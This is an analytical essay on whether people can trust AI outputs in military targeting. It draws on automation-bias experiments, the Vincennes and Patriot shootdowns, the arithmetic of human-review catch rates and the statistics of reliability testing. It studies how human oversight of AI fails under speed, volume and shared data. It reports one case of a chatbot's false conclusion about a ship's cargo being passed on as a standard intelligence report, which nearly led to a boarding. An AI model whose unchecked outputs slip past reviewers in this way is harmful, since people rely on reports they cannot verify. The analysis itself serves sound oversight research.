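Some people conclude that a neural network's answer shouldn't be trusted because nobody can follow the millions of calculations behind it. In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), a paper on computer simulations, the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue that people can be justified in believing a result if the process behind it produces correct results most of the time, even if they have no insight into its steps. They call this view *computational reliabilism*. Similarly, doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anybody knew how it worked. Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that a process is reliable: verification and validation, tests of whether results hold up when assumptions change, the record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

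The Air Force's missile program, which did badly when its sensor data changed, is a hard case for this view. Whether an officer was justified in believing its reports depends on how broadly the process behind them is described, because the reliability changes with the description. "This program examining sensor data" may have had a good record, while "this program examining data from a sensor nearly overhead" had none. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and it arises for every output.

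An officer who has to decide whether to fire needs evidence that the system is reliable, and all four sources supply it mainly for the conditions in which somebody tested or used the system. A reliabilist can reply that the officer's belief is justified if the process is in fact reliable, even if the officer doesn't know that it is. That may be a good account of justified belief, but it doesn't help the officer decide.

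Opacity alone therefore seems to be no reason to reject an output, as computational reliabilism holds. But opacity is a bigger problem in new conditions, where test results are missing and understanding the process could partly replace them. For example, someone who knows that a radar network recognises vehicles by the ground around them has a reason to distrust it in a new place before it makes any mistakes there.

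### Experiments on wrong advice

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, describes one of the best-known experiments on automation bias. Students performed a simulated flying task in which they kept a marker on target and watched a set of gauges. Some also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The students knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid was usually right, but not always.

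When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who faced the same events without an aid. Missing an event this way is called an error of omission. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time, which is called an error of commission. The students had nothing at stake, so the percentages don't carry over to a military crew, but the experiment shows that people can make both errors with correct information in front of them.

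*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied how 9,000 adults in nine countries used advice in a military task. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. They then received advice they believed came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

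People with the least background in AI had a 20% probability of changing their answer after AI advice. The probability peaked at 25% among those with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The evidence for this is indirect, because the measure includes changes where someone sensibly accepted a correction. Switching also varied with skill at the task, from more than 25% of the time among people who got all the practice rounds wrong to 18% among those who got them all right.

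In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, took part in the same experiment. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI's recommendation was wrong in the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to answer the question, cadets switched to it about 8% of the time. The comparison group did so 18% of the time, after adjustment for differences such as sex and practice scores.

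This is encouraging, and Kahn and colleagues call it the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They suggest training may explain the result but say they can't prove this. The public sample dates from 2022 and was much worse at the task, with 52% correct in practice compared with the cadets' 77%. Since there were two possible answers, 52% is barely better than guessing. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission.

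Kahn and colleagues also report "algorithm aversion", the rejection of correct AI advice, in 44% of rounds for cadets and 45% for the public. They conclude that people reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice. The number of rounds analysed casts doubt on this. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 of the cadets' easier rounds should have included it. The analysis covers 516. The paper describes keeping only rounds in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but that would have removed far more than about eight rounds. The 44% therefore probably includes many rounds in which the cadet's first answer was already correct and there was nothing to change.

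Cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%), while the description made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and the cadets' response was sensible given what they knew. But the researchers chose right and wrong advice at random, so the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the other. The cadets could not tell this from the label. Similarly, an officer whose system passed extensive tests somewhere else cannot tell from that label whether the system is any more reliable where it is now being used.

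### Adding a person to a good system

Armed forces often present a human decision-maker as a safeguard, which assumes that a person and a system together do better than the system alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports each difference as Hedges' $g$, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. On average, combinations did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone ($g = -0.23$).

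The outcome of combining people with AI depended heavily on which performed better alone. When people did, the combination outperformed both ($g = 0.46$). When the AI did, the combination performed worse than the AI alone ($g = -0.54$). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from an earlier study. The AI was right 73% of the time on both.

| | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
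| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to accept advice about it, while people who are poor at the task override correct answers and accept wrong ones.

After a distribution shift, an AI that was better than its users can become worse than them, and people who know the subject then become useful again. Averages from ordinary test cases can't show how much those people contribute after such a shift, so these results don't give an army good reason to remove the person from a system just because it beats human analysts in tests. The experiments also date from January 2020 to June 2023, and most involved choosing from a fixed set of answers, so they don't settle how people work with current language models.

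### Why experience teaches so little

People learn what to trust by seeing how things turn out, but users of a good detector see few failures to learn from. Suppose 2% of a detector's reports are wrong and each crew learns the truth about 20 of them. About 67% of crews ($0.98^{20}$) would never have seen the detector make a mistake. Feedback in war can also arrive late or not at all, and until it arrives, a false report looks the same as a correct one.

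A clean record encourages people to check less. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Trainers can respond by mixing known errors into the work. Airport security services similarly project images of weapons onto X-rays of ordinary bags, which keeps screeners alert and gives them immediate feedback. But such exercises can teach only the kinds of error that somebody thought to include.

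Confidence scores could make up for a lack of experience, but they are often least dependable in unfamiliar conditions. Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing people the AI's confidence made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

An update to an AI system can make what people have learned about its errors wrong. Suppose a detector makes 100 errors in every 1,000 reports, all of them over woodland. A crew that knows this checks the woodland reports and catches 80 of the errors, so 20 get through. Engineers then retrain the detector, and it makes only 60 errors, 20 over woodland and 40 elsewhere. The crew still checks only the woodland reports, so it catches 16 errors and lets 44 through. The detector now makes 40% fewer errors, but more than twice as many reach a commander. In experiments in 2019, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that an update could make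 an AI more accurate but lower the performance of the team using it.

Release notes and retraining for the crew would reduce the problem if the engineers knew where the new errors were. To find them, the engineers would need tests that cover the crew's conditions in enough detail. Frequent updates also give a crew less time to notice a pattern of errors before it changes.

### Explanations

Showing people a system's reasons has not helped them trust the right outputs as much as many designers hoped. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In the larger collection of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, explanations made no significant difference on average.

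An explanation can be persuasive without giving the reader any way to test the answer. For images, a common explanation is a heat map that marks the pixels that most influenced the result. If the map marks the vehicle, an officer learns that the network didn't rely on the ground, but not whether the vehicle is a launcher or a lorry. A language model can also write a fluent justification for a wrong answer.

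Explanations are more useful when they point to a fact that somebody can check quickly. If a report identifies a launcher by its four axles but the picture shows three, the officer can reject the identification without knowing anything about neural networks. But a learned detector may not use features that correspond to anything a person could count. Engineers have more time and can run experiments on the model, as Shaya did by hiding the vehicles, so explanations may help more during development than in the seconds before a decision.

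### Volume and time

Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson says the Maven Smart System could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards (GZERO Media, 2026). Processing a target doesn't mean striking it. If 20 reviewers each worked eight hours a day and had to review every target, they would have 9.6 minutes per target at the lower figure and under two minutes at the higher one. Manson says the ability to cross-check is eroding. Oliverio (2026) reports that critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that targeting with AI may outpace people's ability to authenticate its results.

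Legal scholars Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) argue in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* that the delays armies want to remove are also when people raise doubts and verify facts. They don't measure how checks change with speed, but the experiments give their argument modest support. In the nine-country study, people were about three percentage points more likely to change their answers in the harder rounds, which had shorter time limits or hid more of the aircraft.

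Speed doesn't have to reduce checking. MeriTalk's *Former NSA Director* (2026) quotes Keith Alexander, who once led the US National Security Agency, on a redesign in Iraq that cut the delivery time for intercepted intelligence from 16 hours to about a minute. Faster delivery leaves more time to examine a report before its subject moves. Whether anyone uses that time for checking depends on how many decisions commanders expect per hour. Kahn and colleagues similarly point out that procedures can require people to trust a system more than they should. An operator who follows such a procedure isn't showing automation bias, and training operators to be sceptical won't fix the problem.

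### USS Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft and displays data about them. The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had recorded the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but members of the crew had reported that it was descending and gaining speed. One had also reported a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

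The inquiry found that Aegis had worked as designed. It concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role, since the crew expected an attack and interpreted what they saw to fit. The code for an F-14 may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at the airport the airliner had just left.

Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion, saying that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its answer. That goes further than the inquiry, which found that Aegis supplied the correct height, speed and course but left the crew to work out what kind of aircraft it was. So the crew misread correct data more than they rejected a correct identification.

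In the Patriot cases, crews relied on outputs that were wrong. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both men aboard. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of its inquiry, the battery's software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria for that class were broad, and the Tornado's flight path met them. The aircraft's equipment for identifying itself as friendly probably wasn't working. The battery also lacked the communications links that could have given its crew a wider picture.

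The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had focused much more on recognising generic threats than on spotting false alarms. The inquiry thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited. Ten days later, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Horowitz and Kahn describe the two shootdowns as cascades of human and machine failures, to which an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings contributed.

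The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and noted that the army had trained operators to trust the software. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in an area with 60 Patriot units, so the units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If the system misclassified one in every million of these observations, several errors would have been likely, but almost every operator would have seen none.

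Neither Aegis nor Patriot learned to recognise aircraft from examples. Investigators could read the Patriot's criteria and see that they were too broad, and engineers could narrow them, but a learned detector has no such list to inspect. The lessons about human judgement apply more directly to learned systems, because people still have to combine a machine's output with their own expectations in very little time. Telling crews to trust their systems more might have helped aboard the Vincennes, but it would have made the Patriot crews more likely to fire. Crews in both situations needed a quick way to check whether a particular identification was right.

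### What human review catches

The value of a human check depends on the share of errors it catches. If a system proposes 100 wrong targets, a reviewer who catches 80% of them lets 20 through, and one who catches 20% lets 80 through. In both cases, the organisation can accurately say that a person approved every target.

The share of errors that a reviewer catches depends partly on how quickly they have to work. For example, if engineers replace a system with a faster and more accurate one, reviewers may have to work so quickly that they catch a much smaller share of the errors.

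| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Nominations a day | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Wrong nominations | 100 (10%) | 250 (5%) |
| Share of wrong nominations that reviewers catch | 80% | 20% |
| Wrong nominations that get through | 20 | 200 |

The new system's error rate is half the old one's, but ten times as many wrong nominations get through. If the reviewers had still caught 80% of the errors, 50 would have gotten through. These figures are invented. To measure real catch rates for targeting, evaluators would have to run tests in which they insert wrong nominations without telling the reviewers. They would also have to count the correct nominations that reviewers reject, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error.

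A second reviewer adds little protection against errors that both reviewers are likely to miss. Two people who each catch 80% of errors will together let 4 of 100 through, but only if the errors that one misses are no harder than average for the other. Suppose instead that 30 of the 100 errors come from out-of-date entries in a database that the system and both reviewers rely on. Each reviewer catches 90% of the other 70 errors and none of these 30. One reviewer lets 37 errors through, two let about 31 through, and a third can't bring the number below 30. After the first reviewer, a person with a recent satellite image who recognised two thirds of the outdated entries would catch more of the remaining errors than any number of extra reviewers with the same database.

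The strike on the school in Minab involved this kind of shared source. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that AI moved the faulty intelligence into operational decisions faster and with fewer chances to verify it, though AI didn't necessarily create it. They add that interfaces that combine several models can hide where information comes from. Reviewers may then believe they have two sources when they have one.

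Alexander, the former NSA director, said in October 2026 that trained people are the best way to detect bad data. The cadets' results give this some support, but the cadets could compare the advice with a picture of the aircraft. Even a trained reviewer who sees only a database entry labeled "naval facility" has nothing to compare it with.

### Evidence found on request

A system can also mislead people without giving a wrong answer, if they ask it only for evidence that supports what they already believe. Andrew Moore, the first AI adviser to US Central Command, gave an example in a 2026 interview, according to Young Journalists Club's *هشدار سنتکام نشان میدهد خطر هوش مصنوعی، ساخت مدارک سفارشی*. Someone in the military suspects a house in a civilian area and thinks a black pickup truck parked nearby may have a military connection. This person asks an AI to find evidence for the idea instead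 of testing it. Within seconds the system returns 15,000 items that seem to support the suspicion, but the house may still be the wrong one. The outlet is linked to the Iranian state, so it has a motive to choose remarks that embarrass the US military, but the reasoning doesn't depend on who reports it.

The amount of material suggesting that a house is military matters less than whether a search would have found as much for an ordinary house. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the house is military. A search finds a large amount of supporting material for 99% of military houses and, because trucks, phone calls and visitors are common, for 90% of ordinary ones. Finding this much material multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, and raises the probability from 10% to about 11%. An officer who doesn't know how often searches find this much for ordinary houses may think the case is proved.

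Young Journalists Club adds that the 15,000 items may not be independent, since many may repeat one original source or follow from one another. One mistaken informant could be behind thousands of them. An analyst could use the same tools to look for evidence against the suspicion, run the same search on ten neighbouring houses, or trace each item to its origin. According to the outlet, Moore wants people to be able to inspect the chain of evidence before they decide, and wants AI's speed to leave them more time for judgement.

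An incident from spring 2026 shows how an AI system's conclusion can lose the signs that AI produced it. 444.hu's *Az amerikai hadsereg majdnem háborúba keveredett Kínával* (2026), a Hungarian account of CNN's reporting, describes an analyst at a US special operations command who asked a chatbot about an intelligence report on a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public and classified information and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme to the Middle East. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and sent it on.

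The military prepared to board the ship, and one source said aircraft were already in the air, before anyone examined the report closely and discovered both the error and the use of AI. The account depends on unnamed sources, and it isn't clear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Human review did catch the mistake, but readers further along had received a document in the usual format and had no evident reason to trust it less than a report that an analyst had researched and written unaided.

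## How much a finite number of tests can prove

Officers who can't check an output themselves have to rely on the system's test results, but a perfect test score can rule out only high failure rates. Suppose a launcher program classifies 300 test images without a mistake. Its failure rate could be zero, but a program that gets one image in 500 wrong would also have a 55% chance of classifying all 300 correctly.

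### Three divided by the number of trials

Let $p$ be the probability of failure in each trial, and suppose that no trial's outcome affects another's. The chance of $n$ trials without a failure is then $(1-p)^n$. The usual upper limit on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance is only 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of $1-p$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. About 300 trials without a failure therefore support the claim that a system fails less than 1% of the time, and about 3,000 support the claim that it fails less than 0.1% of the time.

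According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), the 5% means that a program whose failure rate is above the limit has at most a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure. It doesn't mean that a program that passes has a 95% chance of being good. If a buyer tests 100 programs that all fail 1% of the time, about five will pass.

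A failure during the test raises the number of trials needed.

| Claim (95% confidence) | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails less than 10% of the time | 29 trials | 46 | 61 |
| Less than 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| Less than 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

Testers who planned 299 trials and saw one failure may be tempted to carry on to 473. If they extend the test only after a failed first run, a program that fails 1% of the time has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. To keep the chance at 5%, they have to decide in advance when testing will stop.

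Assessors also have to decide which kinds of failure to count. If 30 of the 300 images show launchers, only those 30 can reveal a missed launcher, and the program could still miss up to 9.5% of launchers. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that a log that doesn't distinguish false alarms from misses can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use it cautiously.

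A good overall result can also hide a high failure rate in a condition that had few trials. Suppose the 300 trials cover 30 conditions, with ten trials in each. For any one condition, the upper limit on the failure rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/10}$, or about 26%. A program that fails 26% of the time over snow, and only there, has an overall failure rate of 0.86% if it meets all 30 conditions equally often, so "less than 1%" is true for such a mission. But a unit that spends the winter in snow would get about one wrong answer in four. Supporting "less than 1%" separately in every condition would take 8,970 trials without a failure. Ten factors can produce millions of combinations, far more than the 30 conditions in this example.

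### What counts as a separate trial

Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so a recognition program will probably get nearly all of them right or nearly all of them wrong. Suppose a drone films one launcher for ten seconds at 30 frames a second, and the program recognises it in all 300 frames. Counting each frame as a separate trial would support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%. But the 300 frames probably amount to one trial, and one trial without a failure supports only the claim that the program fails less than 95% of the time.

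Running the program 300 times on the same picture provides little more evidence than running it once, since a fixed model normally gives the same answer to the same pixels. A simulator can add random noise to make the runs differ, but then the test mostly measures how well the program handles noise.

Many test sets fall between these extremes. Survey statisticians use a rough correction for items that come in groups. If each group has $m$ items and the correlation between outcomes in a group is $\rho$, then $n$ items count as about $n/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent ones. With 30 clips of ten frames each and a correlation of 0.8, the 300 frames count as about 37 independent trials, and the limit is about 8%. If no test fails, testers can't estimate the correlation, because they can't see whether failures cluster.

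There are good reasons to expect failures to cluster. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe a vehicle's inputs as a path through the space of possible situations. Once the path enters a region where the software fails, it tends to stay there for a while. One failure can also corrupt the software's internal state and make the next more likely. In some of the cases they analyse, a record with no failures justifies less confidence than a record with some, because isolated failures are evidence that failures don't come in long runs, and a record with no failures can't provide that evidence.

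Salako and Muhammad count each decision by a car's safety monitor as a trial, rather than each camera frame, and they regard even these trials as approximately independent at best. For a targeting program, one encounter with one object seems a reasonable unit, though encounters on the same afternoon aren't fully independent because they share the same weather and sensor.

### The argument that testing can't show very low failure rates

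Two papers from 1993 make the classic case against relying on tests for the most critical software: *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, and *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by Littlewood and Strigini. Both are about conventional programs, but most of their reasoning doesn't depend on how engineers made the software.

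The argument starts from the premise that some systems need extremely low failure rates. A common requirement for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. This requirement isn't excessive, because even at that rate, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of at least one such failure at about 10% for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

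The next premise is that engineers can't calculate a program's failure rate from its design. Software fails because of design mistakes, and nobody knows how often ordinary use will trigger the ones that remain. Engineers can give a bridge a safety margin by making its beams thicker than necessary, but software has no obvious equivalent, because a small change in the input can completely change the output. Evidence of a program's reliability therefore has to come mainly from running it.

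Running it takes too long. Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which means an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. Waiting for a single failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by another route. For somebody with no prior beliefs who has watched a program run for $t_0$ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another $t$ hours is

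$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore only 50%.

Fixing faults during testing doesn't shorten the testing enough, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later repairs usually improve reliability less. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini examine, the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers have to regain confidence in the system after each repair.

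The last premise concerns redundancy. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, each version fails once in a million runs, and the system fails only when at least two versions fail together. If the failures are independent, this happens about three times in a trillion runs. But to show independence, testers would have to measure how often versions fail together, which is as hard as measuring the failure rate of the whole system. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, joint failures were far more common than they would be if versions failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini point out that different teams tend to fail on the same hard inputs.

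If these premises hold, nobody can know in advance that such systems are safe enough. This conclusion is narrower than people sometimes take it to be, because it doesn't show that the systems are unsafe. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, also deny ever setting a fixed numerical limit. They write that faster computers now allow far more simulated testing, but that the doubt then moves to whether the simulation and the program that checks the results are correct.

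Testers can realistically show that a launcher detector's error rate is below 1% or even 0.1%. Butler and Finelli calculate that even their one-in-a-billion requirement would take only 16 days to test if a system received one input a month and testers could process each input in a tenth of a second. A detector can also process stored images very quickly, but somebody has to know the correct answer for every image, and collecting thousands of independent, correctly labelled encounters is slow.

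High volume also makes a low failure rate less reassuring. If a system nominates 5,000 targets a day and 0.1% of them are wrong, it makes five errors a day. Testers would need about 5.5 million trials without an error to support a claim of fewer than one wrong nomination a year.

### Prior evidence, design and backups

One reply is that testers usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian statistics lets them combine that knowledge with the test results, but it usually requires a full *prior distribution*, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. Testers can seldom justify a prior in that much detail, and when the tests produce few or no failures, the details they choose can determine the answer.

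*Conservative Bayesian inference* asks for less. Zhao and colleagues suppose that the assessor has a confidence $\theta$, before the test, that the failure rate is no worse than some engineering goal $\epsilon$. The method then considers every prior distribution that fits this statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable result. After $n$ clean trials, the confidence that the failure rate is at most $p$, a less strict bound than $\epsilon$, is at least

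$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

Of the systems that miss the goal, one that fails at a rate just above $p$ is the worst case, because a test is least likely to expose it.

Suppose the goal is a failure rate of 0.01% and the claim is "less than 1%". An assessor who starts out 90% sure that the program meets the goal needs 76 clean trials to reach 95% confidence, instead of the 299 required by the ordinary rule. One who starts out 10% sure needs 517. The method can therefore require more or fewer trials than the ordinary rule. No number of clean trials will support a claim stricter than the goal.

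The 90% is hard to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest using simulations, the record of similar systems, and checks on simple safety components. The radar experiments showed that the record of similar systems is discouraging for a detector that is going somewhere new. A developer's good reputation doesn't add much either. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has produced a good enough product in all $n$ attempts, somebody with no other information should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes, this is 92%.

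A system's design can also provide evidence that it is reliable. Engineers trust a new design more if it is simple and differs little from one that has worked for years, and they can sometimes prove that a program matches its specification. But nobody can write an exact specification of what a launcher looks like in pixels, so a launcher detector can't be proved correct in this way. Small changes are also less reassuring in a learned model, because retraining can alter any of its answers.

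Makers can also introduce a system gradually. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how confidence in an airliner can grow in stages. Flight tests and checks on the design need only justify confidence in the first few aircraft for perhaps six months. If those aircraft operate without a failure, that record helps justify confidence in a larger fleet for the next six months. This works only if early failures would be rare, visible and few enough to accept.

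The most practical response is to avoid needing such a reliable program. British nuclear guidance in the early 1990s told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants needed separate safety mechanisms. Two mechanisms that each fail once in 10,000 demands would fail together once in 100 million if they were independent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini's *Modelling software design diversity* reviews software built in several versions and finds clear evidence that it is somewhat more reliable than a single version. But if the same hard inputs defeat every version, the gain is smaller than independence would give.

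A backup helps most when it is much simpler than the system it protects. A car can have a device that only brings it to a safe stop, and engineers can test that device by ordinary means. A weapon can have a device that blocks firing outside a fixed area. This prevents some terrible errors, but the device can't distinguish a lorry from a launcher inside that area.

### What driverless cars have shown

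Driverless cars are the best example of learned systems building up a long record in public. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, asked how far the cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death (three divided by that rate). Using their conservative method, Zhao and colleagues calculate that an assessor who is already 90% sure that the cars are 100 times safer than people would need 69 million miles, while one who is only 10% sure would need 476 million.

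In 2016 these distances seemed out of reach for a test fleet. Waymo now reports that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in five US metropolitan areas. It says they were in 82% (841) fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That implies about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Waymo also reports a 95% reduction in crashes that caused serious injury or worse.

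These are a company's own figures, but other evidence is consistent with them. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a peer-reviewed comparison covering 56.7 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the largest reduction it found was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury. Compared with recent cars that have modern driver aids, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

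The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, published its own check in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. Its researchers applied one standard to decide which crashes a driver would have had to report to the police, and counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles by Waymo. They couldn't calculate rates for other companies because those companies' mileage wasn't available.

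This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes than human drivers where the cars have operated, but much weaker evidence about deaths. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a human rate of about 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have had only three or four in 270 million. Even with no deaths, the mileage would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's figure, which also holds only if the cars and the conditions stay the same.

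The total also hides local differences. By the end of March 2026, Waymo had driven 80.6 million miles in Phoenix but only 5.4 million in Atlanta. It estimated that human drivers would have had about 50 crashes with serious injuries across all five areas. If the rate were the same everywhere, 1.2 of those crashes would have been in Atlanta. An average human driver would then have about a 30% chance of covering Atlanta's miles without a serious-injury crash, so a clean record there would prove very little. Quartz (2026) also reports that analysts have criticized the cars for travelling only on city roads that the company has already mapped.

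Waymo calls the mileage "retrospective validation" and uses other methods to decide whether its cars are ready. The 270 million miles couldn't have justified the first driverless trip, because the cars hadn't driven them yet.

### Why war offers less evidence

Driving is repetitive. Self-driving cars pass the same junctions every day, and so do many human drivers, which provides a standard for comparison. Some military tasks are also repetitive. An air-defence unit that faces the same type of drone every night can build a useful record, and small attack drones fly thousands of missions. But an army may use other systems only a few times before the war changes, and there is no agreed count of how often human targeting teams make mistakes under the same conditions.

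Crashes are also easy to count. They leave damaged cars, injured people and insurance claims, and the car's sensors record what happened. After a strike, the evidence may be under rubble in territory that the attacker can't enter, and there is no record of a launcher that the program missed. Some outcomes are unclear even in driving. Salako and Muhammad point out that if a safety monitor brakes and no crash follows, that doesn't show that braking was necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened if the car hadn't braked. The same problem arises when a weapon destroys a vehicle before anyone has identified it.

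In war, a detector's failure rate from last month is a poor guide to next month, however many trials it rests on, because opponents look for the detector's gaps. By contrast, very few drivers study a robotaxi's software to make it crash, though they can be careless or drunk.

Finally, a robotaxi company chooses where it operates. It can map and test a district before opening service there, and avoid places with heavy snow until it is ready. An army can also restrict a weapon to a small area, which makes the test evidence more relevant. But the opponent partly determines where the fighting takes place, and commanders may be unwilling to leave a system behind because it was tested elsewhere.

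### When the mission or the model changes

All these limits assume that test cases come from the same distribution as cases in operation. If the two differ, but no kind of case is more than $w$ times as common in operation as in the test, the failure rate in operation is at most $w$ times the failure rate in the test. For example, if 3,000 trials without a failure support a failure rate below 0.1% in the test and $w$ is 10, they support only a rate below 1% in operation. If operation includes cases that could never have appeared in the test, no value of $w$ is large enough, and the test alone sets no limit.

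Old evidence can still support a claim about new conditions if there are good reasons to think that the new conditions are no harder. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, which in their example is enough to show that it is as safe as a human driver there. If the assessor is certain that a second city is no more dangerous for the car, no further miles are needed. If the assessor is 99% sure, the car needs about 19 million more miles, and if 80% sure, about 170 million. The last figure exceeds the original 69 million because the assessor's strong initial confidence in the car applied only to the first city.

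*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a change from winter to summer in the same city. The assessor is 90% sure that summer is no worse than winter, because bad conditions are rarer. Even so, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure can replace only about 120 summer ones, and the benefit of adding more levels off.

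Zhao and colleagues apply the same calculation to a new version of the software. A detector is easier to retest than a car, because engineers can run a retrained model on all the stored test images in an afternoon, whereas nobody can drive 270 million miles again. But if they use the results to choose between versions, those images are no longer a fair test. To claim a failure rate below 1% for the new version without relying on the old evidence, they need about 300 failure-free encounters that played no part in its development.

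## How such systems are evaluated in practice

A count of failure-free encounters means little unless evaluators choose the encounters well, which is most of the work in a sound evaluation. Suppose an army wants a program that finds missile launchers in drone images. Engineers have 40,000 labelled images from eight regions, three cameras and four years. Testers independent of the developer have to find out whether the program is good enough.

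### One detector, from requirement to service

The testers first write down the operating domain: daylight between spring and autumn, no snow, a height of 1 to 3 kilometres, a camera angle of 30 to 60 degrees, and three types of launcher. They also set the pass marks, such as missing no more than 10% of launchers and making no more than one false report per 100 flying hours. A commander can then see that there is no evidence for a mission over snow in January, although the specification itself is not evidence of performance. Real requirements are often too vague for this; "finds launchers reliably in all weather" would be an example. The Department of Defense lists requirements that are too broad, inconsistent or untestable among the difficulties of testing autonomous systems.

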